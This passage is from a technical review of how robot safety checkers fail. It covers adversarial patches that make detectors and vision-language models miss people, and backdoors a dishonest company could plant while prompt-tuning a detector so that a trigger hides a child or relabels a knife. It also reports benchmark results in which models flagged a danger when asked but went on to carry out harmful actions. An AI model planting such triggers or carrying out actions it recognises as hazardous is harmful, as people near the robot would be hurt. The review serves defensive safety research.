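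| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM, box marker | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM, box marker | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM, plain text | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM, plain text | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM, plain text | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Replacing a detector with a VLM therefore does not by itself protect a robot. The VLMs failed between 9.2% and 57.7% of the time, and the two worst were about as vulnerable as Grounding DINO, the detector that supplied the object names on RoboGuard's real robot. How a model failed depended more on its output format than on its type. The two VLMs with a box marker failed almost entirely by omission, as the closed-set detectors did, while the three that write plain text almost always produced a box.

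### How each failure affects two rules

One hazard-based rule forbids any knife handover if a child is present, and another forbids moving a blade within one metre of a person. The table covers a case where the only person in the room is a child wearing the patch. It is based on the assumption that a patch affects a search for "child" the same way it affects a search for "person".

| Failure | "No knife handover if a child is present" | "No blade within one metre of a person" |
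|---|---|---|
| Omission | Wrong approval: the graph lists no child. | Wrong approval: there is no position to measure from. |
| Substitution | The rule still applies and the robot refuses. | Depends on how the robot estimates distance from the box. |
| Displacement | The rule still applies and the robot refuses. | Wrong approval if the box is too far away, or wrong refusal if it is too close. |

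A misplaced box can therefore satisfy the distance rule while the presence rule still blocks the handover. Substitution shows why the details of the robot matter. A robot with an ordinary camera can estimate the distance *d* to a person of known height *H* from the height *h* of the box in pixels and the camera's focal length *f*:

$$d\approx\frac{fH}{h}$$

Suppose the focal length is 500 pixels and a child 1.2 metres tall stands 0.8 metres away. The correct box is 750 pixels tall. If the model instead draws a 250-pixel box around the patch, the estimated distance becomes 2.4 metres and the robot may bring the blade closer. A depth camera would reduce this error because the patch is on the child's body, at nearly the right distance. But the box would still leave out an arm stretched towards the robot.

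Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous than omissions because the rest of the system can catch an empty result but not a confident wrong one. That is reasonable for a robot that has already detected someone, such as one following its owner. But omission is the worst of the three failures for the presence rule, because an empty result is also the correct result in a room without children.

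Two of the plain-text VLMs did well by this standard, with no omissions, but every test image contained a person. The comparison therefore cannot show whether these models detect people or simply output a box for every image. A model that always outputs a box would report a child even in an empty kitchen, and the robot would refuse every handover.

It is also hard to tell from the displacement figures how often the distance rule would wrongly approve an action. A box that covers only the child's upper body can have an overlap of 0.45 and count as displaced, although a robot with a depth camera could still get almost the right distance from it. A box can also pass at 0.5 and still be poorly placed. When the researchers required an overlap of 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. They did not measure the errors in metres.

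### Street images, thresholds and wording

The kind of failure can change with the setting. The researchers applied the same patches to 999 street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded from moving vehicles. In the next table, "misplaced box" is the sum of substitution and displacement.

| Model | Omission, main test | Omission, Waymo | Misplaced box, main test | Misplaced box, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
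| YOLO-World | 15.6% | 22.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 49.4% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 29.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Grounding DINO Tiny failed about equally often on both sets, at 63.6% and 62.1%, but a robot using it would mostly break the presence rule in the first setting and risk breaking the distance rule in the second. A developer therefore cannot measure the mix of failures in one setting and assume it will be the same in another. The Waymo figures come from streets, so they do not predict what would happen in a home. InternVL3-2B's result is the least certain, because the model found only 27.6% of the pedestrians without any patch and its failure rate was calculated from 305 images.

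The threshold strongly affected the open-vocabulary detectors. Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate in the main test was 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 29.3% at 0.2, 63.6% at 0.3 and 81.2% at 0.4. The patch usually weakened the match with "person" but did not eliminate it. A robot could therefore use a lower threshold for "child" than for "cup", though it would then wrongly refuse more actions. How many more is unknown, because the scoring counted a person as found if any reported box fitted and did not penalise extra boxes.

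The VLMs' failure rates depended on how the request was worded. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate of all, 9.2%, with the wording the researchers had used to make the patch, but its rate rose to between 19.7% and 42.7% with three other wordings of the same request. LFM2.5-VL-3B's rate fell from 14.3% with the original wording to between 1.3% and 2.3% with the others. Which of the two models is more robust therefore depends on how the robot's developer words the request.

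### What the comparison leaves untested

The researchers designed all the patches to be printable but tested them only digitally, so the effect of lighting, creased fabric and camera noise on these eleven models is unknown. Printed patches do fool some closed-set detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds at various distances and angles. The patches worked best at close range, which is where a robot hands things to people. Average precision for people rose from 60% near the camera to 85% at nine metres.

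The comparison also tested patches only on people, not on knives, scissors or bottles of bleach. A knife may be harder to attack because it has much less surface than a torso. But small objects also tend to have lower scores even without a patch, as Soon and Hsieh found for Grounding DINO, so a patch wouldn't need to reduce the score as much to hide them.

The comparison tested only patches made with full access to the target model. Anyone can get this access to Grounding DINO by downloading it, although a robot maker may have trained its own copy further. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* shows that an attacker who receives only a detector's output scores can succeed against closed-set models. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether attacks built on other detectors also work on Grounding DINO and GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector. Those attacks made faint changes to the entire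 image, which requires control of the camera feed, so the results don't show whether patches built on other detectors would also work.

### Backdoors planted while adapting a detector

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone builds into a model during training. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in view. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) is the first study of this attack on open-vocabulary detectors.

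In this scenario, a customer has a few hundred labeled images and pays an outside company to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The company uses prompt tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of learned numbers to its image and text inputs. A dishonest company can also train these additions to respond to a trigger. It needs full access to the model and the customer's images, and someone must later put the trigger on an object the robot will see. Because the original model stays the same, comparing its files with the published version would not reveal the tampering.

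Testing the adapted model on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor either, because the customer would see the improvement they had paid for. On a dataset of road vehicles, the tampered model had an average precision of 64.9 out of 100 on clean images, compared with 61.5 for the original.

Raj and Arora tested two main types of attack on six small datasets, again pasting the trigger in digitally. In a misclassification attack, the model labels any object with the trigger as a class the attacker chose. In a disappearance attack, the model stops reporting objects of the chosen class that carry the trigger. Applied to the knife rule, the first attack would make the robot list a marked knife as a spatula, and the second would make it leave a marked child off the list.

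| Dataset (validation images) | Chosen class | Other objects given that name | Average precision for the class, clean | The same, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (250) | Bus | 79% | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium (127) | Jellyfish | 88% | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Shellfish (116) | Lobster | 75% | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal images (41) | Person | 92% | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Aerial images (15) | Car | 83% | 39.8 | 35.2 |
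| Mushrooms (5) | Chanterelle | 100% | 80.4 | 26.3 |

The larger datasets provide better evidence, because the perfect score for mushrooms comes from five images, and in the published example the model called the other mushroom a chanterelle even without the trigger. The method also worked on GLIP, which labeled 89% of marked vehicles "bus".

For disappearance, the paper reports attack success rates of 90% to 100%, but Raj and Arora warn that these figures can mislead. An object counts as vanished if the model does not report it with a confidence above 0.5, even if the model would have missed it without the trigger. One weaker attack scored 100% on the thermal images although the trigger did not lower average precision, which was 55.3 without it and 55.8 with it. The fall in average precision is the better measure, and it shows that the main attack on "person" had a real effect but left some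 people detectable at lower confidence.

The same technique can also make a model report objects that aren't there. The trigger produced a false bus in 94.4% of attempts on the vehicle images. A falsely detected child or knife would cause a safety rule to block a permitted action, which an attacker could use to stop a robot from working.

Two simple defences had mixed results against the vehicle misclassification attack. Blanking out a random half of the image reduced the attack's success rate only from 79% to 63%, while precision on clean images fell from 64.9 to 43.9. Changing the query from "bus" to "a bus" cut the success rate to 4%, but "buses" left it at 71%. Raj and Arora suspect that the backdoor was tied to one exact wording and that an attacker could fix this by training on several. Still, rewording takes almost no effort, and a robot could query the detector for each hazard in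 several wordings and act on any match. Its operator would also have to vary the words for harmless objects, since the attacker's chosen class might be a harmless one such as "spatula".

### Defences that find and remove the patch

Most patch defences look for a suspicious region and erase it before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such methods on eleven closed-set detectors. Without a defence, patches reduced the average precision for detecting people to 30.7 out of 100. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. It uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images. PAD, which divides the image into segments and erases those that look out of place, reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a robot that works among people.

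In photographs of printed patches, PAD also sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. The defence could therefore remove a child from the graph that a safety checker receives. On Grounding DINO, Raj and Arora found that PAD often covered important parts of the object instead of the trigger, and a backdoor's success rate rose from 48% to 50%.

These defences are not guaranteed to work against an attacker who knows about them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, patches redesigned to evade a particular defence often got past it, although PAD held up fairly well. Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, also escaped most defences, but they were weaker attacks that left average precision above 70 even with no defence.

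Training the detector on patched images is another option. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly retrained a YOLOv10 detector against new patches and then made patches against the retrained version. The later patches worked better against other detectors, and the paper concludes that this training alone is not enough. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) instead uses a VLM to compare the image with similar known patches and decide whether it contains one. A robot could refuse a task when the VLM finds a patch, but the method depends partly on having a relevant example in its collection.

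### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it on certain images, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues' ObjectSeeker provides such a proof for object detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, one with each side blanked out. It runs an ordinary detector on the original image and all 120 copies, then combines the boxes.

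If a sticker is on a child's chest, some of the lines will pass beside it and leave the child's head or an arm visible on the other side. The sticker cannot affect what the detector finds in an image that doesn't contain it. The proof covers every position the sticker could occupy. If, for each position, the detector finds the child well enough in at least one image without the sticker, no pattern on the sticker can hide the child.

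The guarantee is that ObjectSeeker will always report a box *b′* with the right class that covers part of the correct box *b*:

$$\frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b|}>T$$

In the main results, *T* is zero, so any overlap is enough. This suits the child-present rule but not the one-metre rule, because a box around only a person's foot would satisfy the guarantee. The researchers also tested a stricter version that requires an overlap of 0.5, but only for patches far from the object.

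The next table shows the share of all objects for which the guarantee held against one square patch covering 1% of the image. YOLOR and Swin are the detectors, and VOC and COCO are standard collections of photographs.

| Position of the patch | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
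| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

A patch worn by a child or stuck to a knife belongs in the last row, where the guarantee covers at most about one object in four or five. The other objects may not be vulnerable, because the proof also allows for patterns that nobody could print. But the robot cannot determine which objects are covered, because the proof needs the correct boxes. In a small test with two half-size patches, the share of objects covered against patches on the object fell to 5.1%.

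*DetectorGuard* (2021) may suit a checker better in one respect, because it guarantees either detecting part of the object or raising an alert. A robot can treat an alert as a reason to stop. But the guarantee does not cover the class label, so the detector could still label a knife as a spatula. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, DetectorGuard also certified fewer objects than ObjectSeeker and raised false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images.

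The presence rule depends only on whether a child is in the picture, not where. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies a list of the classes in an image, without boxes. Against patches covering up to 2% of the image, its certified average precision on COCO was 44.9 out of 100. It could back up a detector for rules about presence, but at that level it would still miss many people or cause many wrong refusals.

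Certification also lowers ordinary performance. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against one strong attack on a YOLOv3 detector, where it reached an average precision of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet, which, unlike ObjectSeeker, has no proof. The result does not show how well NutNet would do against other attacks.

We know of no test of a certified patch defence on an open-vocabulary detector. ObjectSeeker requires no changes to the detector, so engineers could try it with Grounding DINO or YOLO-World. Blanking out half of a knife would probably make the detector call it a knife in some masked images and a spatula in others, as happened with bicycles and motorbikes in the original tests. ObjectSeeker does not merge boxes that have different names, so the checker could receive both labels and refuse the action because of "knife". However, the robot would also wrongly refuse more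 actions, and the detector would have to run 121 times for every image.

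## Look-alikes and objects missing from the detector's list

A blade can enter a robot's scene graph under a harmless name without any sticker, patch or planted trigger. A detector that picks names from a query list cannot name an object correctly if the right name is not on the list. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the detector then either gives the object another name from the list or ignores it. The first outcome is an open-set error, and Miller and colleagues point out that training on huge collections of web images does not prevent it. A model may have been trained on images of thousands of box cutters, but it cannot label one "box cutter" if the robot's developer left that name off the list.

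### A box cutter and two incomplete lists

Suppose a robot must not hand a sharp tool to a child, but its developer wrote the rule to name only knives and scissors. The detector looks for "knife", "scissors", "pen", "cup" and "child". A box cutter on the desk looks much like a thick marker when its blade is retracted and more like a knife when the blade is out. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.25.

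| Query word | Blade retracted | Blade out |
|---|---|---|
| pen | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| knife | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| scissors | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| cup | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| **Label and verdict** | "pen", approval | "knife", refusal |

Both labels are wrong, but "knife" happens to be a name that the rule covers, so the robot refuses the second handover by luck. If *Q* is the query list, *R* the set of dangerous names in the rule and *s*(*x*, *q*) the similarity between object *x* and word *q*, the rule applies to an object above the threshold only if

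$$\arg\max_{q\in Q} s(x,q)\in R$$

"Box cutter" is missing from both *Q* and *R*. A developer who notices only that it is missing from the detector's list might add it there. The detector would then label the tool correctly in both positions, but the checker would approve both handovers because box cutters would still be missing from the rule.

| | Rule names knives and scissors | Rule also names box cutters |
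|---|---|---|
| **Detector's list lacks "box cutter"** | Refusal only when the tool looks like a knife | The same, because no object ever gets the label "box cutter" |
| **Detector's list has "box cutter"** | Approval in both positions | Refusal in both positions |

Adding a name to the rule can only make it refuse more often, while adding a name to the detector's list can lead the rule to refuse an action it used to approve or approve one it used to refuse. A dangerous object missing from the rule is also easier to find, because the developer can go through the detector's list and mark each word as dangerous or harmless. This check will not reveal a dangerous object that is missing from the detector's list. An allow list, which permits only named harmless objects, would not help with the retracted blade that is labeled "pen" either, because "pen" would probably be on it.

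Some checkers have only one of the two gaps. Even without a rule that names box cutters, RoboGuard's language model would probably infer that an object called "box cutter" is sharp, so only the gap in the detector's list would matter.

### How often models name unlisted objects

Miller and colleagues measured open-set errors by running every image through each model twice. In the first run, the query list contained every class in the dataset, and they collected the correct labels. In the second run, they removed the names of all the image's labeled objects from the list. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the list would lack "dog" and "sofa". They counted any label the model gave in this run as an open-set error, because the correct names were missing. They then tested whether a confidence threshold could separate the correct labels from the errors.

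The tests covered six classifiers, which label a whole image, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO photographs. The table gives the range across models, using each model's best confidence measure.

| Threshold | Classifiers | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough to keep 95% of correct labels | 46–58% of accepted labels are correct | 6–22% of accepted labels are correct |
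| High enough that 95% of accepted labels are correct | 3–11% of correct labels survive | 16–49% of correct labels survive |

The two figures were 8.1% and 42.2% for DETIC, the detector in the HomeRobot experiment with stickers. A robot using DETIC would have to choose between accepting many wrong labels and discarding more than half of the right ones. Discarding labels is dangerous too, since some of them may belong to real knives.

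These percentages depend on the test, which used every image once with its objects on the list and once with them left off. If the list covered nearly everything in a room, a larger share of the accepted labels would be correct. A detector can also make many errors on one image, and some made 300. But the classifiers give only one label per image, and a threshold could not cleanly separate their errors from their correct labels either.

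Detectors designed to flag unfamiliar objects still miss most of them. The best-performing method in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found 39.2% of the objects outside its known classes on a fully annotated version of COCO, and 18.1% on LVIS, a dataset with many more categories.

### Why a longer list can make labels worse

Giving the detector a much longer list of names may increase its errors. Miller and colleagues tried a version of this with the classifiers, adding names related to the existing classes but not too close to them. As the list grew, the models made more mistakes on listed objects and became worse at rejecting unlisted ones.

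Ordinary accuracy falls when words are added to the list because a model such as CLIP scores each word separately and picks the highest. A new word can outscore the right name but cannot raise the right name's score, so it can only help with the objects it names. Adding "letter opener" helps the robot recognise letter openers, but it may then give some knives that label. That mislabelling does no harm if the rule also covers letter openers.

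Another remedy is to add extra words to the list solely to match unlisted objects. The robot treats a match with one of these words as "unknown". Miller and colleagues used meaningless strings such as "braxl". With 2,500 of them, the classifier ImageBind made 22,872 open-set errors instead of 50,000, but its accuracy on listed objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Results for the detectors varied widely. When the researchers gave DETIC 100 random embeddings in place of words, it made no open-set errors, but its correct detections fell from 14,670 to 371.

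Adding names of related objects works better than adding random words, up to a point. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) used a language model to write such names for each class, then measured the share of unlisted objects a model accepted at a threshold that kept 95% of the listed ones. On an existing test, this share fell from 49.9% with five extra names per class to 40.6% with 60. On the paper's own harder test, it levelled off near 59%, then rose to 60.9% with all the available names.

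### Detectors in which the words affect each other

Grounding DINO and similar detectors mix the query words into the image features before they label anything, rather than scoring each word separately. The list therefore affects how they represent every object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cost of Omission* that a list can also be too short for these detectors.

The researchers gave the large version of Grounding DINO eight names to look for in each COCO image. For every 100 objects whose names were not on the list, the detector reported 52 under one of the eight names. Another detector, LLMDet, reported 58. In one image, Grounding DINO reported a vase as a "bowl" with a score of 0.294. They kept reports with scores as low as 0.05, so a robot with a higher threshold would make fewer of these errors. A threshold of 0.3 would have narrowly excluded the vase.

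The remedy worked better when the added names matched objects in the image. Such names raised Grounding DINO's average precision for the eight listed classes by 12.4 points, while the same number of names of absent objects raised it by 0.7. The detector could not report any of the added names, so the improvement came from better image features. Zhang and colleagues then used CLIP to suggest eight names for each image automatically. This reduced errors per 100 unlisted objects from 52 to about 11 for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 25 for LLMDet.

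Their method still doesn't let the detector report the added names. That suits a user who wants only bowls, but it could be dangerous in a safety checker. If the added names stopped the detector from calling the box cutter a "knife", the box cutter would disappear from the graph and the robot would lose its accidental protection. A safety checker would need to let the detector report the added names, and it would need a rule that covers the dangerous objects among them.

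Related names can also interfere with each other. In one example, names related to "train" lowered the score of a real train, so the method removes suggestions that are too close to a listed name. A developer who adds "blade", "cutter" and "dagger" to catch more knives should therefore check that the detector still recognizes a knife as "knife".

The same effect occurs with people. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used detectors to search for people and lost belongings in 14,980 forest images. GLIP's average precision for people was 48.6 when the query was "person" alone and 58.7 when it also included "gloves". Grounding DINO's varied between 55.2 and 58.7 depending on the other words in the query. OWLv2, which processes the words and the image separately, scored 58.0 with every query. If a robot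 using GLIP changes its query list for each task, its ability to detect a child may also change.

A long query list can worsen detection by a VLM that writes its answers as text. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL to find eight classes of object and gave it either those eight names or all 80 in the dataset. In both cases, it could answer only with the eight. Its score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 37.5 to 28.3 out of 100 with the longer list. Developers therefore need to test the query list with the model the robot will use.

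### Look-alikes

A complete list doesn't help if the model confuses two of the listed objects. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 258 photographs. Each photograph clearly showed an object, such as a newspaper, and the researchers chose a similar object that was absent, such as a magazine. They asked direct questions and questions that assumed an absent object was there, such as which side of the picture it was on.

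| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the visible object in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the absent look-alike in the image? | 77.8% |
| A question that assumes a randomly chosen absent object is there | 72.8% |
| A question that assumes the absent look-alike is there | 43.5% |

The last row resembles an ordinary household request. Someone who asks a robot to bring "the juice on the counter" assumes that there is juice, and a VLM may answer as if there is, even when the only bottle contains orange floor cleaner. In the five models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, accuracy on this type of question fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when the model reasoned before answering. The ten models came from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and Llama families, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems. One of them, Qwen3.5-Plus, also chose the pairs of objects and had the highest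 score.

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the same risk in a robot arm that pours and moves things in a kitchen. It reports that the system may match visually similar containers to the wrong phrase in an instruction, but does not measure how often. Before each action, the software checks that the named container exists in the scene and that the arm can move without a collision. If the robot has confused two containers, these checks would pass, because both containers exist and both may be easy to reach. The system asks the user when an instruction could refer to more than one object, but only if both have labels that fit the request.

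*Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,200 generated images of dangerous look-alikes, including half-hidden weapons, a bottle of acetone that looks like water, and a bottle whose nitric acid label is smudged. Each image comes with a question that sounds harmless, such as whether the liquid is suitable for rinsing glassware. A model had to identify the hazard and explain the danger.

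| Model | Chemicals | Home | Industry | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 46.7% | 19.6% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 68.6% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| o3, listing hazards first | 88.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to zoom in | 91.4% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |

OpenAI's o3 improved greatly when it had to list the visible hazards before it received the question. The image was the same in both cases, so many of its original failures were probably not recognition errors. Training a much smaller model to enlarge suspicious parts of the image gave the best results in all four areas. The scores come from only about 240 test images, and they do not measure how often the models would raise an alarm over real water.

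Part of a dangerous object may also be out of sight. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Harmful Object Detection*, collected ordinary pictures of knives and a set of hard cases, including knives that were small, at an odd angle, against a background of a similar colour, or visible only by the handle. A YOLOv5 detector trained on the ordinary pictures had an average precision of 95.0 for ordinary knives and 49.7 for the hard cases. Adding hard cases to its training raised its precision on them to 74.9 and left its precision on ordinary knives almost unchanged at 95.1. The hard test set had only 77 knives, and YOLOv5 is now an old model. Still, a knife in a block or a drawer often shows only its handle, so a developer should include such pictures in any test.

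None of these studies reports how often a detector confuses the pairs that matter most in a home, such as drink bottles and cleaner bottles, or toy tools and real ones.

### Blur, noise and weather

Poor images make all of these errors more likely. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on images that they had pixelated, blurred as if by motion, or distorted as if by hot air. They measured the share of its accuracy that each detector kept:

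$$\text{robustness}=\frac{\text{accuracy on degraded images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

The best predictor was the visual backbone, the part of the model that turns pixels into features. The table shows average precision on COCO with and without pixelation.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Pixelated | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |
| MM-Grounding DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
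| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| Grounding DINO-T | Swin-T | 48.5 | 29.3 | 60% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| YOLO-World v2-L | Convolutional network | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |

The three detectors with the Swin-L backbone kept similar shares of their accuracy, although their other parts and their training differ. YOLO-World lost by far the most. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, YOLO-World resisted adversarial patches much better than Grounding DINO, so a developer cannot use a model's resistance to patches to predict how accurate it will be with a dirty lens.

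Better wording did little to restore the lost accuracy, and Pathak and colleagues conclude that language contributes little once noise has damaged the visual features. Soon and Hsieh found that a specific name such as "knife" can raise the score of a clear picture, but it cannot replace details the camera failed to capture. A larger backbone or training on degraded images is more likely to help. Pathak and colleagues' own method made the detector about as robust as retraining all of it would, while adjusting 96 times fewer parameters.

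Accuracy fell more for small objects than for large ones, and detectors did much better on images with one or two objects than on images with ten. Overlap between objects made little difference. A small knife on a crowded counter is therefore a difficult case even if nothing covers it. In real driving images, cloudy and overcast scenes visibly shifted the detectors' features, while rain and snow had little effect on them. The accuracy figures combine missed and misnamed objects, so they cannot show how often blur would make a detector label a knife as a spatula and how often it would make the detector miss the knife and leave it out of the graph.

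### The cost of false alarms

A developer could reduce wrong approvals by searching for many hazards at a low threshold, but the detector may then report absent hazards. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, asked detectors to look for one object at a time, including objects that were not in the image. In their opening example, Grounding DINO labels a golden retriever "tractor" with high confidence. At a threshold of 0.25, one version of LLMDet averaged 2.4 false detections per image for each absent object. At that rate, searching one image of a kitchen for ten absent hazards would produce about 24 false detections.

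Ruis and colleagues trace the problem to the step that mixes words into the image features. When "tractor" is the only word available, every part of the image absorbs some of its meaning, because the model has no "none of the above" option. Detectors that keep words and images separate did not have this weakness. For the others, the researchers added neutral entries to the query, called attention sinks, to absorb the unwanted influence. At a threshold that allowed one false detection per 20 searches for an absent object, the sinks raised the average precision of the smallest LLMDet from 0.140 to 0.326. Almost all the false detections disappeared, but some look-alikes remained, such as an ordinary pumpkin labeled as a jack-o'-lantern.

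The harm from a false alarm depends on what people or machines do next. In October 2025, an AI security system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, identified a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025), armed police handcuffed and searched the student, although the school's safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon. The report attributes this to miscommunication among administrators after the alert. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) classifies the event as an incident that caused actual harm. A household robot that made the same mistake but only refused to pick up the packet would have caused a minor inconvenience.

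## Checkers that judge the image directly

Most of the errors described so far reach the checker through a list of names, so one possible remedy is to remove the list. Instead, the robot sends a VLM the camera image and its next action, and the VLM classifies the action as dangerous or safe. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a checker on a simulated robot arm. The checker receives the user's instruction, an image and a short tag for the type of movement, such as "pour" or "insert", and returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or refuse, and a brief reason. If it refuses, the software holds the arm still.

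This checker still has to recognise the knife and the child, but it does so inside the model. Let *x* be the image, *a* the action, *L*(*x*) the labels and *V* the verdict:

$$\text{with labels: } V=f\big(L(x),a\big)\qquad\qquad \text{directly: } V=g(x,a)$$

When a checker uses an object list, an engineer can print *L*(*x*) and see that it contains "spatula" where it should contain "knife". A checker that judges the image directly has no such list, so it is hard to tell whether an error came from recognition or reasoning, as when CORE's VLM left out a wet-floor sign. Adversarial patches can also make some VLMs overlook people, so removing the list doesn't prevent that attack.

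### Recognising a risk and acting on it

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs' answers about a danger with their actions when they control a robot. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous and 12 safe scenes on a simulated kitchen table. Some hazardous instructions state the harm, such as placing a knife on a baby, while others sound ordinary, such as closing a microwave when a cat is in the way. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them all.

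Twelve VLMs controlled the arm from camera images, choosing actions such as "pick", "place" and "refuse". In a separate test, each model received the same images and instructions and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm when in control |
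|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot did not refuse on safety grounds but still caused no harm, usually because it failed at the task. This is why Llama 4 Maverick caused so little harm. Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky, but only Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 refused in more than 70% of episodes.

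The gap supports using a separate checker, since a model that misses a danger while moving an arm often identifies it when asked only about danger. But Chang and colleagues asked the yes-or-no question only about hazardous instructions. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, so the second column doesn't show how many harmless actions such a checker would block.

The researchers sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes by the short comments that the models wrote as they worked:

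- In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the victim, or the source of the danger as a hazard.
- In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them correctly, often only as a place to put something, and showed no sign of seeing a danger.
- In 16.3%, it showed that it saw a danger and went ahead.
- In 8.7%, it misidentified the victim or the hazard, for example by describing a lit stove as off.

Only the last group clearly consists of recognition errors. The first is ambiguous, because the models chose their actions before writing the comment, and a comment that omits the baby does not prove that the model failed to detect it. Most of the models had judged the same instructions risky when asked, which suggests that they could often get the information they needed from the image but did not use it.

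Misidentification occurred in 21.0% of harmful episodes when the victim was a baby, compared with 3.7% when it was a kitten. Sometimes the models called the baby a doll, an error that a label-based checker can also make. They did this so often in early runs that the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that everything in the images was real. A stronger reminder, that people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4% of episodes. The baby was a computer model, so the error may be rarer with real children. A household robot will also encounter real dolls, and a prompt that rules them out would cause wrong refusals.

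Poisoning was the hardest category. The robot was told to put medicine or a cleaning product beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten, and the models refused only 6.7% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while noting that it was staying clear of the baby. It had recognised the baby but guarded against a collision rather than poisoning.

### A test that includes safe actions

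Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, tested ten general models on 300 questions, of which 100 describe a hazardous action and 200 a safe one. Each question gives the camera views, the state of a simulated robot and about one second of motor commands. The model estimates the probability that the commands will cause a hazard, such as a collision, a dropped object or a knife touching a hand. The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

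$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hazards detected}}{\text{all hazards}}+\frac{\text{safe actions passed}}{\text{all safe actions}}\right)$$

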